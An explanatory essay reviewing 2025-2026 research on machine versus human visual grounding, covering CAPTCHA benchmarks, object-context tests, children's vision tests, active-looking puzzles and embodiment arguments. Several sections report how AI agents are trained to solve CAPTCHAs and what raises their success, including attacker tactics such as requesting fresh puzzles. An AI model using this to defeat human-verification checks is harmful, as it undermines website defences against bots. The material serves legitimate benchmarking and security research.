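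Thirty people, tested on a sample of 60 puzzles, answered 99.6% correctly. Ten models, connected to a browser through the same agent program, scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, while guessing would give 16.7%. On the text puzzles, seven models each scored exactly 13.5%, or 27 out of 200. The most likely explanation is that they detected nothing and kept choosing the same option.

With the background dots removed, most models could read nearly all the text, and the best identified 75.5% of the objects, so the moving background had been the main obstacle in those tasks. But the best score on human actions was still only 29.5%, compared with 100% for people. Models apparently also have trouble interpreting a moving body from a few dots, even when nothing hides it.

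Because the agents had seen only occasional screenshots of each film, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models ten frames per second directly, with no browser to operate. Scores rose only to between 17.0% and 20.9%. Missing frames therefore can't fully explain the low scores, though the models still received only a third of the frames that people saw. GPT-5.4 also reached 20.8% when it controlled the browser through its own built-in tools, the best result among the thirteen agents. Guessing would usually score lower on 600 puzzles, but the best of thirteen results is more likely to be high by chance than any single result.

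Zhang and colleagues call the perception of motion "a robust foundation" for telling people from machines, although elsewhere they say they don't claim machines can never do it. The first statement goes further than their evidence, because they considered only attackers who use general multimodal models. Estimating how points move from one frame to the next is an old problem in computer vision, and a program written for it would not have to process a video as these models do. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier animated CAPTCHAs that programs solved by extracting information from the frames. The models they tested date from the spring of 2026 or earlier.

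### What training and a better interface change

The low scores of untrained agents can be misleading, because a little training may raise them a great deal. *CaptchaArena*, by a different team (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt the twenty puzzle types of *Open CaptchaWorld* with 50,000 new puzzles. Its starting model, with 9 billion weights, solved 11.4% of the 4,000 test puzzles.

The model completed a submission in only about a fifth of all attempts, which accounts for most of its failures. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit the answer automatically, but never scored above 0.5% on the sixteen that require the user to press a submit button.

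The researchers fine-tuned the model on 12,000 puzzles with worked solutions, which raised its score to 70.5%. Further practice, with a reward based on whether the page accepted its answers, raised it to 71.7%. During fine-tuning they trained only the language model and left the image network unchanged. The image network had therefore already been supplying enough information for most of these puzzles, but the model had lacked the skill to turn it into the right actions.

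Two people who tried the same puzzles solved 94.1% of them. Four of the twenty types account for three fifths of the remaining gap. Three commercial models the team had not trained (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. The best score on the original twenty types was 40% in May 2025. The puzzles and the interface have changed since then, but people scored almost the same on both versions, which suggests that they were about equally difficult.

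The older interface also made some puzzle types impossible. The agent program in *Open CaptchaWorld* often selected items from a list of page elements, which doesn't work for tasks such as dragging a piece to an exact position. Zhang and colleagues report that on another collection of 18 puzzle types, every agent using this program scored zero on six.

In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem outside CAPTCHAs. In one task, the agent has to drag a shape into its outline, but the shape moves by an unknown multiple of the mouse's movement. If the mouse moves 100 pixels, the shape moves 50 and the shape still has 200 pixels to go, the agent has to work out that the mouse must move another 400. Leading models struggled with tasks that required learning how a control works by trying it.

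Lu and colleagues let the agent move the mouse, press the button and release it as separate actions, with a new picture after each one. A model trained this way succeeded 50.0% of the time across six tasks, four of which required the agent to learn how a control works. A model trained to make each click or drag as a single action succeeded 19.6% of the time. Further training raised the score on the dragging task from 41.3% to 92.0%. A weakness that looks lasting in one test may therefore disappear once someone trains a model for the task. But two tasks that involved rotating part of a picture reached only 27.3% and 11.3% after similar training.

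Developers of GUI agents have good reason for such training, because a single CAPTCHA can stop an otherwise successful task. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small set of CAPTCHAs meant for routinely checking new models.

However, training brings back an old problem for attackers, because a model trained on twenty types of puzzle may fail on a new one. Zhang and colleagues note that training an earlier solver on seven types improved its overall performance on types it had not seen, but made it worse at some of them. A website that invents new types often enough might stay ahead of attackers for a while, as long as its visitors can still solve them.

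### Right answers, different behaviour

An agent may give the right answer without solving the puzzle as a person would. Song and colleagues tested this with a stricter version of eight of their puzzle types, in which a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks, drags and page changes matched the intended way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4's from 65.8% to 26.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3% to 45.0%.

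The size of the fall depended heavily on the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to zero on a puzzle about restoring a scrambled picture from tiles, but only from 63.0% to 60.3% on one about rearranging a board. GPT-5.4 did better on the tile puzzle under the stricter rules, rising from 36.5% to 50.3%. Extra requirements can't make a puzzle easier, so the two versions must have differed in some other way or the scores must vary a lot between runs.

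These results show that agents often reach the right answer by steps the designers did not expect. They are weaker evidence that people behave differently, because the published comparison tested eight models and no people. Some people might also fail under the stricter rules, for example by clicking near the edge of an icon or dragging a piece back and forth.

*MCA-Bench* compares people with models, and people gained far more from repeated attempts. They placed the sliding block correctly 74.0% of the time on the first try, and 98.0% had succeeded by the second. The fine-tuned model succeeded 36.0% of the time on its first try and only 36.5% within five. If its tries had been independent, as the usual formula for retries assumes, it would have reached 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%, but it repeated its mistakes. An attacker could avoid some of this by asking for a new puzzle after each failure,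 but the formula clearly overstates how much a second try at the same puzzle helps a model.

Luo and colleagues also suggest that models divide a task into more steps than people do. For a puzzle in which the user clicks icons in order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, including remembering the order and checking the page after each click. But the researchers had asked o3 to estimate the number of steps from a checklist. Its count therefore shows how it described the task, and it may have solved the puzzle quite differently.

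Liu and colleagues based their designs on the same idea, that agents plan too much where people rely on intuition. They found that on older types of CAPTCHA, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash tended to succeed less often on the types where it reasoned more. Harder puzzles may simply take more reasoning. When they directly varied the amount of reasoning on the new puzzles, more reasoning raised the same model's score slightly, from 0.6% to 3.2%.

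## What remains of the claim that context grounding is uniquely human, 2025 to 2026

Other researchers use "grounding" for more abilities than the one Liu and colleagues mean, and the claim that only people have them is more plausible for some than for others. Four are worth separating:

- Using a scene to identify an unclear object. Someone sees a blurred white shape next to a kettle and takes it for a mug.
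- Trusting the object when the scene misleads. Someone opens the fridge, finds a bunch of keys beside the butter and still recognises them as keys.
- Tying words to exact places in an image. Someone hears "the boy second from the left" and puts a finger on him in a class photograph.
- Relating an object to a situation, a purpose or a body. At dinner, someone hears "could you pass me that?" and knows which dish the speaker wants and how to reach it.

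By 2021, some networks benefited about as much as people did from seeing an object in a scene that fitted it. Newer tests of multimodal models cover all four abilities, but people have answered the same questions in only a few.

### Objects that don't belong

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested what multimodal models do when an object is present in an unlikely scene or absent from a likely one. They started with 50 yes-or-no questions from an older test, such as whether a picture of a baseball field contains a baseball bat. They kept each photograph and the correct answer but asked about a different object. For the baseball field, they asked about a vehicle, which was present but had little to do with baseball. For a field with a cow, they replaced "truck" with "sheep", which was also absent but much more plausible.

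Four models, including GPT-5, had macro F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones. Macro F1 combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds, averaged over "yes" and "no". Guessing would score about 50.

Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the photographs are identical, but the questions are about different objects. An object that doesn't belong in a photograph may also be smaller or more hidden than what the photographer meant to show, and a sheep looks much more like a cow than a truck does. With only 50 questions, the experiment shows that the new questions were harder, but not that the scene made them harder.

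The main test has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. To find objects that didn't fit a scene, the researchers gave GPT-5 a written list of the larger objects in a photograph and asked whether each smaller object would be expected there. They used objects for which it answered no. For questions whose correct answer was "no", they used CLIP to choose absent objects that matched the scene well, such as an oven for a kitchen without one. The table shows both kinds of error for two multimodal models and two object detectors.

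| Model | Missed an object that was there | Reported an object that wasn't | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 11.4% | 78.6 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8.3% | 44.9% | 72.5 |
| OWLv2 | 36.9% | 18.6% | 72.0 |

GPT-5 missed unexpected objects more often than it reported expected ones that were absent. Grounding DINO did the opposite and reported almost half of the absent objects. Both errors would be expected from a system that relies on the scene when evidence from the object itself is weak, as in the earlier example of the soap on the desk.

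Size explains some of the misses, since the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. But GPT-5 also found fewer large objects here than in the older test, 84.3% compared with 94.3%. For small objects, its rate fell from 78.2% to 67.9%. If the scene caused these differences, a fitting scene helped GPT-5 about equally with small and large objects, whereas it had helped people mostly with small ones. Another model, InternVL3-9B, was closer to the human pattern, as its rate fell 19 points for small objects and 10 for large ones. The two tests asked about different objects, so these are only rough estimates of how much a fitting scene helps.

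*ORIC* has no ordinary human score to compare with these results. The researchers checked 300 of the questions by hand and found errors in 2%, so a person who looks carefully can presumably answer nearly all the questions correctly, which would put the models of 2025 well behind.

Some of this gap is easy to close. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions, rewarding correct answers, and its score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. After training, it wrongly reported 10.2% of the absent objects, down from 15.3%, but still missed 24.1% of those present. The model had mostly learned to reject objects that the scene merely suggested. It also improved by three points on AMBER, a separate test of objects, their properties and their relations, so it had not just learned the format of the questions.

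Li and colleagues connect the errors to a theory that language models invent facts because of how developers reward them. Training often gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, so guessing is worthwhile, and the scene is a good basis for a guess. This reasonably explains the invented objects, but the small improvement in missed objects suggests that something else contributes to those.

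Mengmi Zhang, who led the 2019 study of how people use scenes, later worked with Pavarino and other colleagues to collect answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including object detection (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, 2026). Human and AI judges then tried to tell which answers came from people, in 72,191 tests. As the title indicates, the difference between people's and machines' answers is shrinking. However, these tests measure how closely a machine resembles a person, and a machine could fail one by finding more objects than a person would.

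### Knowing what something is and where it is

Researchers usually score location using either points or boxes. In *ChartREG++*, a 2026 test that uses charts, a point is correct if it falls on the right object or within five pixels of it, and a box must meet the half-overlap rule that Hossen and colleagues used for their detectors. A model that names everything in a picture correctly can still score zero if it gets the locations wrong.

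In the autumn of 2026, models were still much better at naming what was in an image than at locating it. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 transcribed text in images with 95.2% accuracy but scored only 43.4% on locating it, while GPT-6 Astra scored 97.5% and 76.8%. Roboflow sells computer-vision tools and gives no human score for comparison. Still, the results fit those from CAPTCHAs, where models often named the right icons but clicked in the wrong places. They also show that the problem is worse in some leading models than in others.

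### Tests for children

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to measure vision with as little help from language as possible. They wrote 388 questions of 22 types, drawing on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Depending on the type, the solver might follow a tangled line to its end, count stacked blocks when some are hidden, or find the two identical figures among many similar ones. Few of the questions show an ordinary scene. They test whether a model can keep track of exact shapes and positions, which it needs to do to tie words to places.

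Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 14.2%. Gemini 3 Pro counted the blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no counting mistakes.

The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds but above the three-year-olds. According to the abstract, even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", but that can't be true of the whole test if a model that gets half of it wrong outscored them. All the children came from a single school population.

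Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into words too early. For example, a model looking for the piece that fitted a gap described each piece as having a "shoulder" or a "narrow neck" and lost the exact outline. People compare the shapes directly. To test this idea, the researchers had image generators draw their answers on the pictures. The best generator solved 18.3% of 280 questions and none of the mazes. The generators were different models scored under different rules, so this result is only loosely comparable with the 49.7%, but being able to draw the answer was clearly not enough.

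Scores rose quickly after January. In results from the July 2026 launch of the Chinese model Kimi K3, reported by ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. These models could write and run Python programs, for example to enlarge part of a picture or measure a distance. The tools may account for much of the rise, so it doesn't measure how much the models' own vision improved in six months. With the tools, though, the models had come within a few points of the adults.

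*ResVision* (2026) separates the effect of the models from that of the tools more clearly, because the same four models answered the questions with and without a new method. The method changes how a program resizes the image and lets the model inspect details while keeping their surroundings in view. The adult scores in the table come from the original study.

| Type of question | Number | Models asked directly | Models with ResVision | Adults |
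|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 163 | 42.3% | 78.1% | 92.3% |
| Recognising patterns | 51 | 64.1% | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Understanding space | 91 | 39.7% | 68.1% | 94.7% |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 40.0% | 50.7% | 94.6% |

Over all 388 questions, the average score rose from about 44% to about 72%. Many of the earlier failures must therefore have come from the way models received and inspected the image. But accuracy at following a line through a tangle improved much less than accuracy on the other tasks, and remained 44 points below that of the adults.

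### Looking more than once

In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a much harder test of that kind of task. It has 17 types of puzzle that people can't solve at a glance. In one, the solver follows a rope through all its crossings and lists the labels along the way. In another, the solver counts the patches on a cloth that have exactly the same outline as a template. A program generated each puzzle as a diagram with a known answer, and an image generator then turned the diagram into a realistic photograph.

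The researchers chose shapes and positions that are hard to put into words. For example, twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise distances, far more than a short description can contain. A solver that describes the picture once and then works from the description will lose the information it needs.

Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 ActiveVision puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved nine (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%). In the same month, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, another set of basic visual tests. The gap is partly because it had Python for BabyVision and no tools for ActiveVision. Coding agents, which could write and run their own vision programs, solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the ActiveVision puzzles. They had particular trouble following ropes and paths, and often failed to detect when their programs had gone wrong.

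ActiveVision's scoring also magnifies small weaknesses, as Asirra's twelve pictures did. A model that judges each of twenty patches correctly 95% of the time will get all twenty right only about 36% of the time, and an answer that is off by one counts as wrong. The human score shows that the standard is fair, but the models' scores give little information about how close their answers were.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack robust "active visual observation", which means returning to an image to check a guess. The results are consistent with this but don't show that the lack of it causes the failures. A model could return to the image many times and still process it poorly. The researchers also point out that a model may shift its attention among the patches of an image as it reasons, so its design doesn't rule out looking again. If people who saw the pictures for only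 a fifth of a second did as badly as the models, repeated looking would be a much better explanation for the usual gap between them.

Other evidence suggests that looking more often isn't enough. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images and gave them tools for inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%. The questions also require scientific knowledge, so they test vision less directly than ropes and patches do.

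### What the speaker means and what a thing is for

Understanding "could you pass me that?" requires using context to work out what "that" means. *MM-Conv*, a 2026 test, contains 4,211 references to objects from 6.7 hours of conversation in changing 3D environments. Some references were plain nouns, while others made sense only in the conversation. Models often failed to find the right object. Accuracy rose by 11 to 22 percentage points when the researchers split the task into two steps, first working out what the speaker meant and then finding it in the image. In many of the failures, then, the model could have found the object if it had been given a clear description of it.

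People also point to show what they mean. *Beyond Language* (2026) introduces more than 15,000 first-person examples in which a pointing hand shows which object a phrase refers to. Leading multimodal models had trouble with these too, but a model that combined the gesture and the words in separate reasoning steps located the objects much more accurately.

Using one's own position in a scene seems to be harder. *SITE* (2025) tested spatial understanding with single images, sets of images and videos, including tasks about how a scene would look from another position. Leading models did worse than human experts, especially in orientation. The best models of late 2026 still have difficulty with Humanity's Sixth Sense, a broader test of intuitive reasoning about images and videos. Scale Labs, which runs the test, lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra second with 53.6%. Without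 human answers to the same questions, these scores can't show how large the remaining difference between models and humans is.

Machines have caught up with people in one test of working out what things are for. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small interactive worlds without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player has to explore, infer the rules and form a plan. Every world must be solvable by people without training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its new model scored 99.9% and used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The worlds are abstract puzzles, much simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen, but a player can't solve them by recognising familiar objects.

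Machines were furthest behind in physical work. According to the *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report on AI, robots succeeded in 89.4% of tasks in simulation but only 12% of real household tasks. Not all such failures come from vision, because a robot can recognise a cup and still drop it.

### The case for a lasting human difference

Babies learn to see from far fewer images than machines do. Science 2.0's *At 2 Months, Babies Can Categorize Objects* (2026) describes evidence that two-month-old infants may already sort objects by category. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day and looks at three things a second has had about five million glances by that age. Meta trained DINOv3 on 1.7 billion images, over 300 times as many. This estimate is crude. Many of a baby's glances also fall on the same few things, which makes the achievement more impressive.

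A baby's experience also depends on what the baby does. Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas, studies this in a laboratory built like an apartment, with nearly 30 cameras in the ceiling and walls. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how babies wear a headband with two cameras that follow their eyes and a third that records what is in front of them. The babies and their parents play with toys, and Yu studies what each of them looks at. A child who turns a cup around gets a new view of it while wondering about it, whereas a model trained on web photographs does not affect which picture comes next. Yu's findings may eventually help machines learn too, so this difference may not be permanent.

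Zhang and colleagues trace the argument about active looking to earlier research. In the 1960s Alfred Yarbus showed that people's eyes take different paths over the same painting depending on the question they are trying to answer. Computer-vision researchers later proved that some problems, such as recovering an object's shape from its shading, have a unique solution only if the observer can move. The strongest version of the argument is the sensorimotor account of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who argue that seeing consists in knowing how the view will change as one moves. If they are right, a system that has never moved doesn't see a cup as people do, even though it can name one.

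Each of these arguments has a good reply. Evolution shaped the infant brain long before birth, so a baby has more preparation than its two months of looking. Chen and colleagues cite the hypothesis that people are born with systems for representing objects and space. More importantly, machines' need for more examples when learning doesn't limit what they can do afterwards. *ORIC* also shows, by training on 600 questions, that a model with broad pre-training can pick up some new visual habits from very little data.

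The argument about movement is strongest for an observer limited to a single view, but many machines no longer are. Agents can enlarge part of a picture, and robots can walk around a cup. The low score on real household tasks shows that robots don't yet use their bodies well, but it isn't evidence that a body gives people some understanding of images that machines will never have.

### The case for an engineering gap

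The opposite view is that machines fail because of specific faults in their inputs, tools and training, which developers can fix one at a time. The clearest example is *ResVision*, where better image handling raised the same four models' average score by 27 points. The low scores of January 2026 were real, but the explanation that models lacked basic visual abilities was at least partly wrong.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) goes further, using language models that had learned only from text. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained an adapter with about 50 million weights to turn images into input the models could use. The largest language model had 743 billion weights, so the adapter was less than a ten-thousandth of its size. The combination answered 71.4% of the questions in MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with pictures. Apparently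 a system can answer questions about images without a body or early visual experience.

That figure should be discounted somewhat, because MMMU tests knowledge as well as vision. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on it without seeing the pictures. The study also found that abilities missing from the training data, such as comparing two images, did not appear however large the language model was. Supporters of the engineering view can answer that developers should add such comparisons to the data, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models will close every gap by themselves.

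The harder problem for this view is that some weaknesses have persisted through several improvements. Following a line through crossings was a major weakness in BabyVision, improved least with *ResVision* and remained difficult for the coding agents in ActiveVision. The cause may be ordinary, such as image networks merging neighbouring lines when they cut a picture into patches. Until someone finds and removes it, the engineering explanation of this failure is a prediction, though a fairly good one given the speed of other improvements.

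### What "uniquely" requires

The claim that an ability is uniquely human is false if even one machine has it. Failures by today's machines can't establish the claim, because the next machine may succeed. ARC Prize's page on ARC-AGI-3 still carries the statement "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The first sentence may have been correct at the time, but a test that a model has since solved is no longer evidence for it.

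The claim's truth also depends on whether it means that machines lack an ability or that they are worse at it than people. Experiments in 2019 and 2021 showed that machines can use a scene to identify an unclear object. They can also recognise objects that don't fit the scene, since GPT-5 found about 71% of the unexpected objects in *ORIC*. Detectors have matched words to locations in images for years. None of these abilities is uniquely human. People were still more reliable than the tested models at recognising unexpected objects in 2025 and at following ropes through crossings in mid-2026. But a difference in reliability has to be measured again for each generation of models, which would not be necessary if the ability were unique to people.

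It is less clear whether machines can relate objects to a situation, purpose or body, because that phrase covers so much. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the purpose of unfamiliar things about as well as people do. But nobody has shown a robot that can deal with an ordinary dinner table as well as a ten-year-old can. If the claim is that grounding requires human bodily experience, no machine will ever qualify, but only because the definition excludes machines. That claim would hold even if a machine passed every visual test anyone could devise.

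The sensorimotor account is a better reason than today's test scores to expect a lasting difference, because it explains why a passive system might always miss something. But it would separate observers that move and act from those that don't. Robots and crows also move and act, so the ability would not be uniquely human.
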